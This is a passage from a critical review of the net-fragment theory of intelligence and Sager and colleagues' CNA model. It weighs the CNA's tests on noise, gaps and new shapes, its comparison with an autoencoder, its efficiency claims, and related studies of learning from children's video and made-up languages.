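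With learning switched off, Sager and colleagues presented shapes that had not occurred in training. Some were kinked lines joining four random points. Others were hand-made drawings of 64 by 64 pixels, including digits, letters, a house, a star, a wheel and a clock. The second stage represented all these kinds of shape. They interpret this as the recombination of learned fragments into new nets.

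This is weak evidence, because a network that copied the output of the filters would have passed the same test, and the second stage starts out as such a copy. The test does show that learning on straight lines did not destroy the representation of other shapes. That could have happened, because a neuron at a corner has fewer supporters than one in the middle of a straight line, and after training the rising exponent could have removed it.

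The published pictures of new shapes also show only which neurons stayed active. The theory requires the neurons of a drawing to form one connected net, which can be checked directly using the definition of a net. Sager and colleagues draw the connections for a diagonal line, but they ask readers to take the activity in the other pictures as the visible trace of a net.

### Noise

Filtering noise is a better test, since a copy of the input would keep all the noise. Sager and colleagues call their noise Gaussian, but in the main experiment they flip binary filter outputs at random. The noise enters after the filters, so the second stage has to deal with all of it.

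At the highest level, each of the four filter outputs at a location has a 20 percent chance of flipping. The chance that none of them flips is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.41, so the share of locations with at least one error is

1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.59.

The "59% noise" in the results therefore means that 59 percent of locations are disturbed, while 20 percent of the individual outputs are wrong. In a 32 by 32 image, about 820 of the 4,096 outputs are wrong.

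In most settings, the CNA returned about 95 percent of the flipped neurons to their original state, whatever the noise level. The remaining five percent would be about 40 neurons at the highest noise level. The output stayed very consistent when up to 47.8 percent of locations were disturbed (a 15 percent chance of flipping), and the lines were still distinguishable at 59 percent.

The 95 percent figure means little by itself because most of the image is empty. Most flips therefore turn on a neuron that should be off, and a system that silenced every neuron would correct all of those. Sager and colleagues also report recall, the share of the neurons active without noise that stay active with it, and precision, the share of the neurons active with noise that were also active without it. They concede that these values may look low, but argue that a score above 21.2 percent is enough to tell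 the lines apart, because the two most similar lines share that percentage of their active neurons. This is a modest standard, since an output can identify the line and still be far from a clean picture of it.

It is also unclear how much of the filtering comes from cooperation between second-stage neurons. Most of the noise disappears at t = 0, when these neurons have all been silent and can't yet support each other. Their only support then comes from the filters, through feedforward connections that also span 11 by 11 locations and are also trained, so they act as a learned template. The recurrent loop that the theory is about removes more of the noise in later steps. Running the model with the lateral connections switched off would show how much they add.

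The measurements cover the 59 training lines. Sager and colleagues also added noise to the new shapes, but show the results only as example pictures. Measuring precision and recall on these noisy shapes would test composition far better than the clean drawings do, because the model would have to keep an unfamiliar shape while removing unfamiliar noise.

### Gaps

The lateral connections can also switch on a neuron whose filter detected nothing. Sager and colleagues deleted one to seven pixels from the middle of each line. The model reliably filled gaps of up to three pixels, and it sometimes filled six-pixel gaps completely and seven-pixel gaps partly.

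A rough count shows why longer gaps are harder to fill. A neuron in an unbroken line has ten neighbours within reach along the line, five on each side. Each missing neuron has eight of these neighbours in a three-pixel gap, but only five in a six-pixel gap.

The six-pixel result required softer settings, with γ = 0.6 + 0.2t and a threshold of 0.5, so a neuron needs only 31 percent of the largest support at t = 0. Softer settings fill more gaps but also let more noise through, so a user has to balance the two. Some gaps, such as the space between two separate strokes, are real and should not be filled. Sager and colleagues suggest that a higher area with knowledge of whole objects could eventually replace the hand-set threshold.

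### Comparison with an autoencoder

Sager and colleagues compared the CNA with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Both received the output of the same four filters. The CNA's weight count can be calculated from the published sizes of its connection tables (40 × 44 × 11 × 11).

| | CNA | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
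| Weights | 213,000 | 777,000 |
| Different lines in training | 59 | 59 |
| Images processed in training | 30,000 | 2 million |
| New shapes | Represents them | Fails to capture them |
| Noise (share of locations disturbed) | Lines distinguishable up to 59% | Lines represented up to 11.5%, then much worse |
| Deleted pixels | Recovers slightly fewer, with fewer errors elsewhere | Recovers slightly more, with more errors elsewhere |

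The autoencoder's training set was 67 times larger, but it only repeated the same 59 lines more often. The repetition helped the autoencoder reproduce those lines almost perfectly and gave it no information about other shapes. Its encoder also halves the image's width and height four times, down to 2 by 2, so it can't pass a new drawing through unchanged. Given this design, its failure on kinked lines and houses is unsurprising.

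The noise comparison is not quite fair either. Both models were trained on clean lines, but the CNA has a built-in mechanism, with hand-chosen settings, for removing poorly supported activity, while nothing in the autoencoder's training rewarded it for removing noise. A denoising autoencoder, which is trained to recover clean images from corrupted ones, would have been a more suitable comparison. Beating one small autoencoder falls far short of establishing Sager and colleagues' conclusion that the CNA is competitive with state-of-the-art deep learning.

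### Earlier designs and missing parts

Sager had already tried a more ambitious design in the master's thesis *Self-Organisation in a Biologically Inspired Learning Framework Based on Bernoulli Neurons* (2023). A further stage stored prototypes of objects, mapped the net fragments to them and sent feedback. Lateral support removed up to 91.7 percent of the activity caused by noise and filled gaps of up to eight pixels. With feedback from the prototypes, the model filled gaps of up to 20 pixels. However, the images again contained only straight lines, so continuing the line was always correct. The result is therefore weaker support than it appears for the idea that a higher area fills in what is missing.

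In the preface, Sager recalls developing two other models in the first seven months and writing an entire thesis about them. They performed promisingly but did not seem a convincing basis for a doctorate, and Sager discarded them five months before the deadline. The CNA is at least the fourth design. The 2022 paper doesn't specify an algorithm, and much of what makes the CNA work, such as the normalization and the rising exponent, comes from later engineering. The CNA's success supports the theory only to the extent that these choices follow from the theory.

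The CNA is still far from ordinary vision. Its filters are hand-made, and it has not processed natural images or recognized an object. Sager and colleagues say they avoided standard image collections because dense textures would obscure how local features relate to the overall structure, and because such images would require better filters and an area for objects. These are sensible reasons to postpone photographs, but they are less convincing for MNIST, which Sager and colleagues also name, because it consists of handwritten digits on a plain background. In the 2022 paper, however, von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe expect fragments to form in texture.

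### The efficiency claim

When *Neural Computation* put net fragments on its cover, ZHAW announced that the approach had shown the potential to be "orders of magnitude more sample and energy efficient". In another announcement, *CAI Research accepted for publication at the top journals*, ZHAW mentioned robustness to noise and better generalization but made no claim about efficiency.

The experiments do not support the stronger statement. Sager and colleagues chose the number of training images for both models, and gave the autoencoder 67 times as many to make it a stronger rival, so the difference is not evidence of sample efficiency. Testing that would require training both models on fewer and fewer images to see when each one fails.

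They also did not measure energy use, and the CNA does not obviously need less computation than the autoencoder. The CNA applies its 213,000 weights at each of 1,024 locations, which takes about 218 million multiplications per time step. The autoencoder has more weights but applies most of them to a much smaller grid, so it needs only about 8 million multiplications for an entire image. On an ordinary processor, a single time step of the CNA therefore takes nearly 30 times as much work as a whole image takes with the autoencoder. Specialized hardware could reverse this by skipping silent neurons, because the competition in step 3 keeps at least nine in ten neurons silent, but nobody has reported running the CNA on such hardware.

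## What the paper says about AI, and how it was received

Von der Malsburg and colleagues argue that the AI of 2022 generalizes poorly beyond the examples people give it and has little autonomy. They blame the poor generalization on the lack of a strong inductive bias. By little autonomy they mean that people choose a narrow goal, collect data for it, and find a suitable network design and settings by trial and error. Each system then serves a single application at great expense. They cite the time and money spent on self-driving vehicles as an example.

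### The proposed route

Von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe want a learner to acquire the tools for modelling its surroundings before it learns to pursue goals in them. Animals begin acquiring these tools before birth and continue when young by trying out their senses and movements. The closest counterpart in AI is developmental robotics, in which robots learn skills step by step, as infants do.

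The learner then ties scenes to its innate goals through schemata. Von der Malsburg and colleagues give two reasons why this should be quick. The schema already picks out the relevant parts of the scene, so the learner can more easily work out what caused a success or failure. The model of the scene also describes objects and movements at several levels of abstraction, so a few new or stronger connections are enough to store an experience.

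Suppose the wind carries a lioness's scent to an antelope, which runs away. The lioness could connect the failure with that antelope, that patch of grass, or the wind direction in any hunt, and only the last would help her elsewhere. Von der Malsburg and colleagues say that the new connections must form at a suitably abstract level. They attribute the ability to find this level to "an appropriate kind of meta-learning" (learning how to learn), which they do not describe. This is a serious gap, because choosing the right level is most of what it means to generalize. They also don't say which goals and schemata a machine would need.

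For humans, von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe add culture to their account. They say that new goals grow out of a few innate tendencies, such as wanting to please or imitate others, and that people absorb many of their schemata through words or symbols. If so, text is rich in schemata, and a system trained on it might acquire many of them without the earlier stage.

### The charges at the end of 2026

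The criticism that AI generalizes poorly is now much weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1991, so no human-provided example contained the answer. Models are also rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR.

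Progress is uneven, however. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A narrower version of the charge therefore still holds for work that depends on judgement, though two kinds of task are limited evidence.

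The paper's criticism of AI's lack of autonomy now holds only in part. A general model can take a written goal and work towards it without anyone collecting data for that goal or redesigning the network, so the complaint about single-purpose systems is out of date for this kind of work, though people still set the goals. Driverless cars, the paper's own example, are in wide service on city streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Such trouble with an unusual situation is to be expected if the critique is right, but it now limits a working service.

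### How much data a child receives

Machines could match people at many tasks and still need far more data to learn them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the language model Llama-3 with the 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have encountered. The ratio is 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude, although the paper gives the difference as three to four. Since 2023 researchers have competed to narrow this gap in the BabyLM challenge, whose main tracks limit the training text to 100 million or 10 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026).

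Counting words leaves out everything a child sees. Von der Malsburg included it in a talk at ZHAW in November 2021. ZHAW's *How can kids learn so much faster than transformers?* (2021) reports that he highlighted how much more training data neural networks need. Yet the slides, von der Malsburg (2021), *Human Learning vs. ANN Learning*, contain a calculation that points the other way. They assume that a child takes in five sensations per second, each of one million bits, for eight hours a day. Over three years that makes

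10<sup>6</sup> × 5 × 28,800 × 1,095 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits,

or about 160 terabits. The slides put the training text of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, at 300 billion tokens of 20 bits each, or 6 terabits. By this count the child received about 26 times as much raw data as GPT-3. At the same 20 bits per token, Llama-3 received about 300 terabits, not quite twice as much as the child.

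Von der Malsburg's answer is again that a small virtual reality program could generate the whole stream, so there is much less to learn than the raw figure. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the stream a child needs in order to learn it. He also gives the example of a child who has seen a cat, a dog and a horse and needs only one picture of an okapi to recognize one. This is impressive, but the child has had years of visual experience by then, so the fair comparison is with a network that has already trained at length.

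### Networks trained on children's recordings

Orhan and Lake (2023) ran a more direct test in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They trained networks, without labels, on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Most of the networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and start with no information about which patches are neighbours. Orhan and Lake then tested the networks on nine tasks, such as classifying objects and marking their outlines.

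Networks trained on a single child's recordings reached 65 to 70 percent of the score achieved by the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. An untrained network reached 19 percent. Training on a tenth of ImageNet gave about the same result as training on one child's recordings. But the child-trained networks gave more weight to backgrounds. Those that filled in half-hidden pictures got colours and rough outlines right but did poorly on details such as a dog's legs.

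Orhan and Lake conclude that an innate ability to separate objects may be unnecessary, but they leave open whether human-level understanding requires stronger biases. The recordings total only about 40 days of waking life, and Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be about a hundred times larger. More data would presumably help the networks. But the networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights to reduce a measured error. Brains may not be able to do this, so the results could overstate what a brain would learn without innate help.

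*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a similar 2024 study of word learning, in which Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from one child in the same collection. The model began to link words to what they refer to.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, built in a little more structure. Their network sees one video frame, f₁, and only 10 percent of the patches of a second frame, f₂, from a fraction of a second later. It has to predict the whole second frame, f̂₂, and training minimizes the average of

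‖f₂ − f̂₂‖².

The few visible patches can't show what everything looks like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and use the patches to infer what moved. After training, Aw and colleagues can probe the network by changing its input. To outline a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of it and see which other parts of the predicted image move too.

They trained the network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. It could then judge from a pair of stereo images which of two points was farther away, with more than 90 percent accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network processed the video only once, in roughly the order the child had lived it.

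The structure mattered. When Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames, performance on the same videos fell substantially. They propose that a small scaffold (the network design, the learning rule and the programs that query the network) is innate, and that experience supplies the content. They note that such a scaffold is compact enough to fit through the genomic bottleneck.

This supports von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe on one point, that the right built-in structure matters when data are limited. But the structure here is a well-chosen prediction task and a few short programs added to a standard transformer, and it works without net fragments. The study also covers only physical basics, not named categories or object permanence (the understanding that a hidden object still exists). Aw and colleagues lack matching data from children to compare with the network's results.

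### Combining words by rule

Generalization also means putting known parts together in new ways, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not explain. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this ability with made-up words. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. They showed 25 people 14 examples and asked them to carry out 10 new instructions. The answers followed the rules 80.7 percent of the time.

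Lake and Baroni then trained a small standard transformer, with 1.4 million weights and no special machinery for rules, on 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. With its weights frozen, the best version solved the task given to people. Its answers followed the rules 82.4 percent of the time when sampled at random from its predictions, and every time when the most probable answer was used. Lake and Baroni also report that the method got every answer wrong on standard tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures.

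Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found failures on tasks closer to the model's training. They took a version of the model trained only on rule-following answers and gave it 100 new instructions in the same language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It solved 51 of the instructions under every assignment and 25 under none. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. It could learn a word for repeating something between two and eight times, the range in its practice tasks, but not a word for "once" or "nine times".

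Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new instructions to people, so nobody knows how much better people would do. They also argue that good behaviour would not be enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise finds that the model fails to combine parts reliably. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives more favourable evidence. It describes a network trained on many tasks that correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together.

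These experiments are relevant to the gap in the 2022 proposal because Lake and Baroni's method is a concrete form of meta-learning. Their network did generalize, but mostly within the range of what it had practised. If the brain finds the right level of abstraction through meta-learning, the theory still has to explain what the brain practises on and why its learning generalizes beyond that practice. The failures of such a small network are weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

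### Von der Malsburg on transformers

The 2022 paper refers to "the lack of compositionality in artificial neural networks", meaning that these networks cannot build structured wholes from reusable parts. A year later, von der Malsburg granted that transformers can do this. He credited attention, the mechanism by which a transformer finds elements that stand in regular relations to each other and merges part of their content. His evidence was translation, which relies on analogies between the structures of sentences.

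This was less of a reversal than it seems, because the slides from 2021 already state that "neural circuits can represent language" and that structure should develop on its own instead of being put in by hand. They list behaviour, semantics and generalization as the remaining problems, and include the question of whether scaling up would be enough or AI needed further scientific breakthroughs.

In 2023 his main reservation was about where the structure comes from. Animals are born with simple but complete abilities and learn by dealing directly with the world, while transformers absorb regularities from large amounts of material that humans have already structured. He suggests that their learning algorithms may work more like "copying devices". He also notes that they have no drives of their own, and that researchers have "a mind in a bottle" but cannot make sense of its arrays of numbers.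 He considers it an open question whether such systems could form their mental patterns through direct contact with the environment.

Two approaches now offer partial answers. Aw and colleagues' network, a transformer, learned about depth and objects from raw video that nobody had labelled or selected for teaching. But it did not act, and the child wearing the camera had chosen where to look. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts, but usually after training on human text. Neither is the machine von der Malsburg has in mind, which would start with a few drives and find its own way in the world.

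### Publication and reception

The 2022 paper has probably remained a preprint. FIAS, von der Malsburg's institute in Frankfurt, lists it under the journal *Cognitive Computation* as "under revision". His profile page at IZN Frankfurt names the same journal without that remark, but links to the preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists only the preprint, and von der Malsburg and his colleagues cite only the preprint in their 2025 paper with Sager and Deriu. "Under revision" normally means that reviewers have asked for changes, but their requests are not public.

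The university's announcement, ZHAW's *New Theory Explains Intelligence as Emergent Phenomenon*, calls the explanation "totally novel" and credits the paper with putting the theory of knowledge on a new footing and laying the basis for autonomous vehicles and robots. It also states that the brain's structure mirrors the environment "ahead of all learning". That goes further than the paper, in which net fragments for visual textures form during months of early experience.

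ZHAW held a panel discussion on the theory on 27 April, most likely in 2022. According to ZHAW's *Interdisciplinary panel discussion at the CAI*, von der Malsburg gave an introduction, and four researchers then joined him, Stadelmann and Grewe on the panel: Matthew Cook (neuroinformatics), Rudolf Füchslin (complex systems), Mike Martin (the psychology of ageing) and Thomas Ott (computational life sciences). Ricardo Chavarriaga moderated. Panelists said AI had not fully achieved self-chosen goals, common sense or intentions, and they stressed the role of culture. Someone suggested that growing computing power might even be a hindrance, because researchers lose the ability to learn from small datasets. ZHAW's report does not attribute these points to individual speakers and mentions no objection to the theory.

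Füchslin, Ott and Chavarriaga later worked on a project to build net fragments into modern deep networks, described in ZHAW's *Stability of self-organizing net fragments as inductive bias for next-generation deep learning*. A CHF 189,504 fellowship from the digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities funded the project from September 2023 to August 2025. ZHAW's list of publications from the project doesn't include the CNA paper. It has two entries, one analysing how attention develops during the training of transformers and the other proposing a programme for the humanities in the age of AI.

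Von der Malsburg, Grewe and Stadelmann also developed the theory themselves in a September 2022 conference abstract, *Making sense of the natural environment*, where they compare net fragments to jigsaw pieces that fit together in countless arrangements. They add that the environment must also consist of a finite set of types of structural fragment. This is more specific than the claim that the environment has low Kolmogorov complexity, and researchers could test it by checking whether the number of fragment types needed to describe natural scenes levels off as they add more scenes. The abstract, von der Malsburg's 2023 paper and the CNA all come from the authors and their collaborators. The outside studies of children's recordings and of made-up languages address some of the same questions but do not test net fragments.
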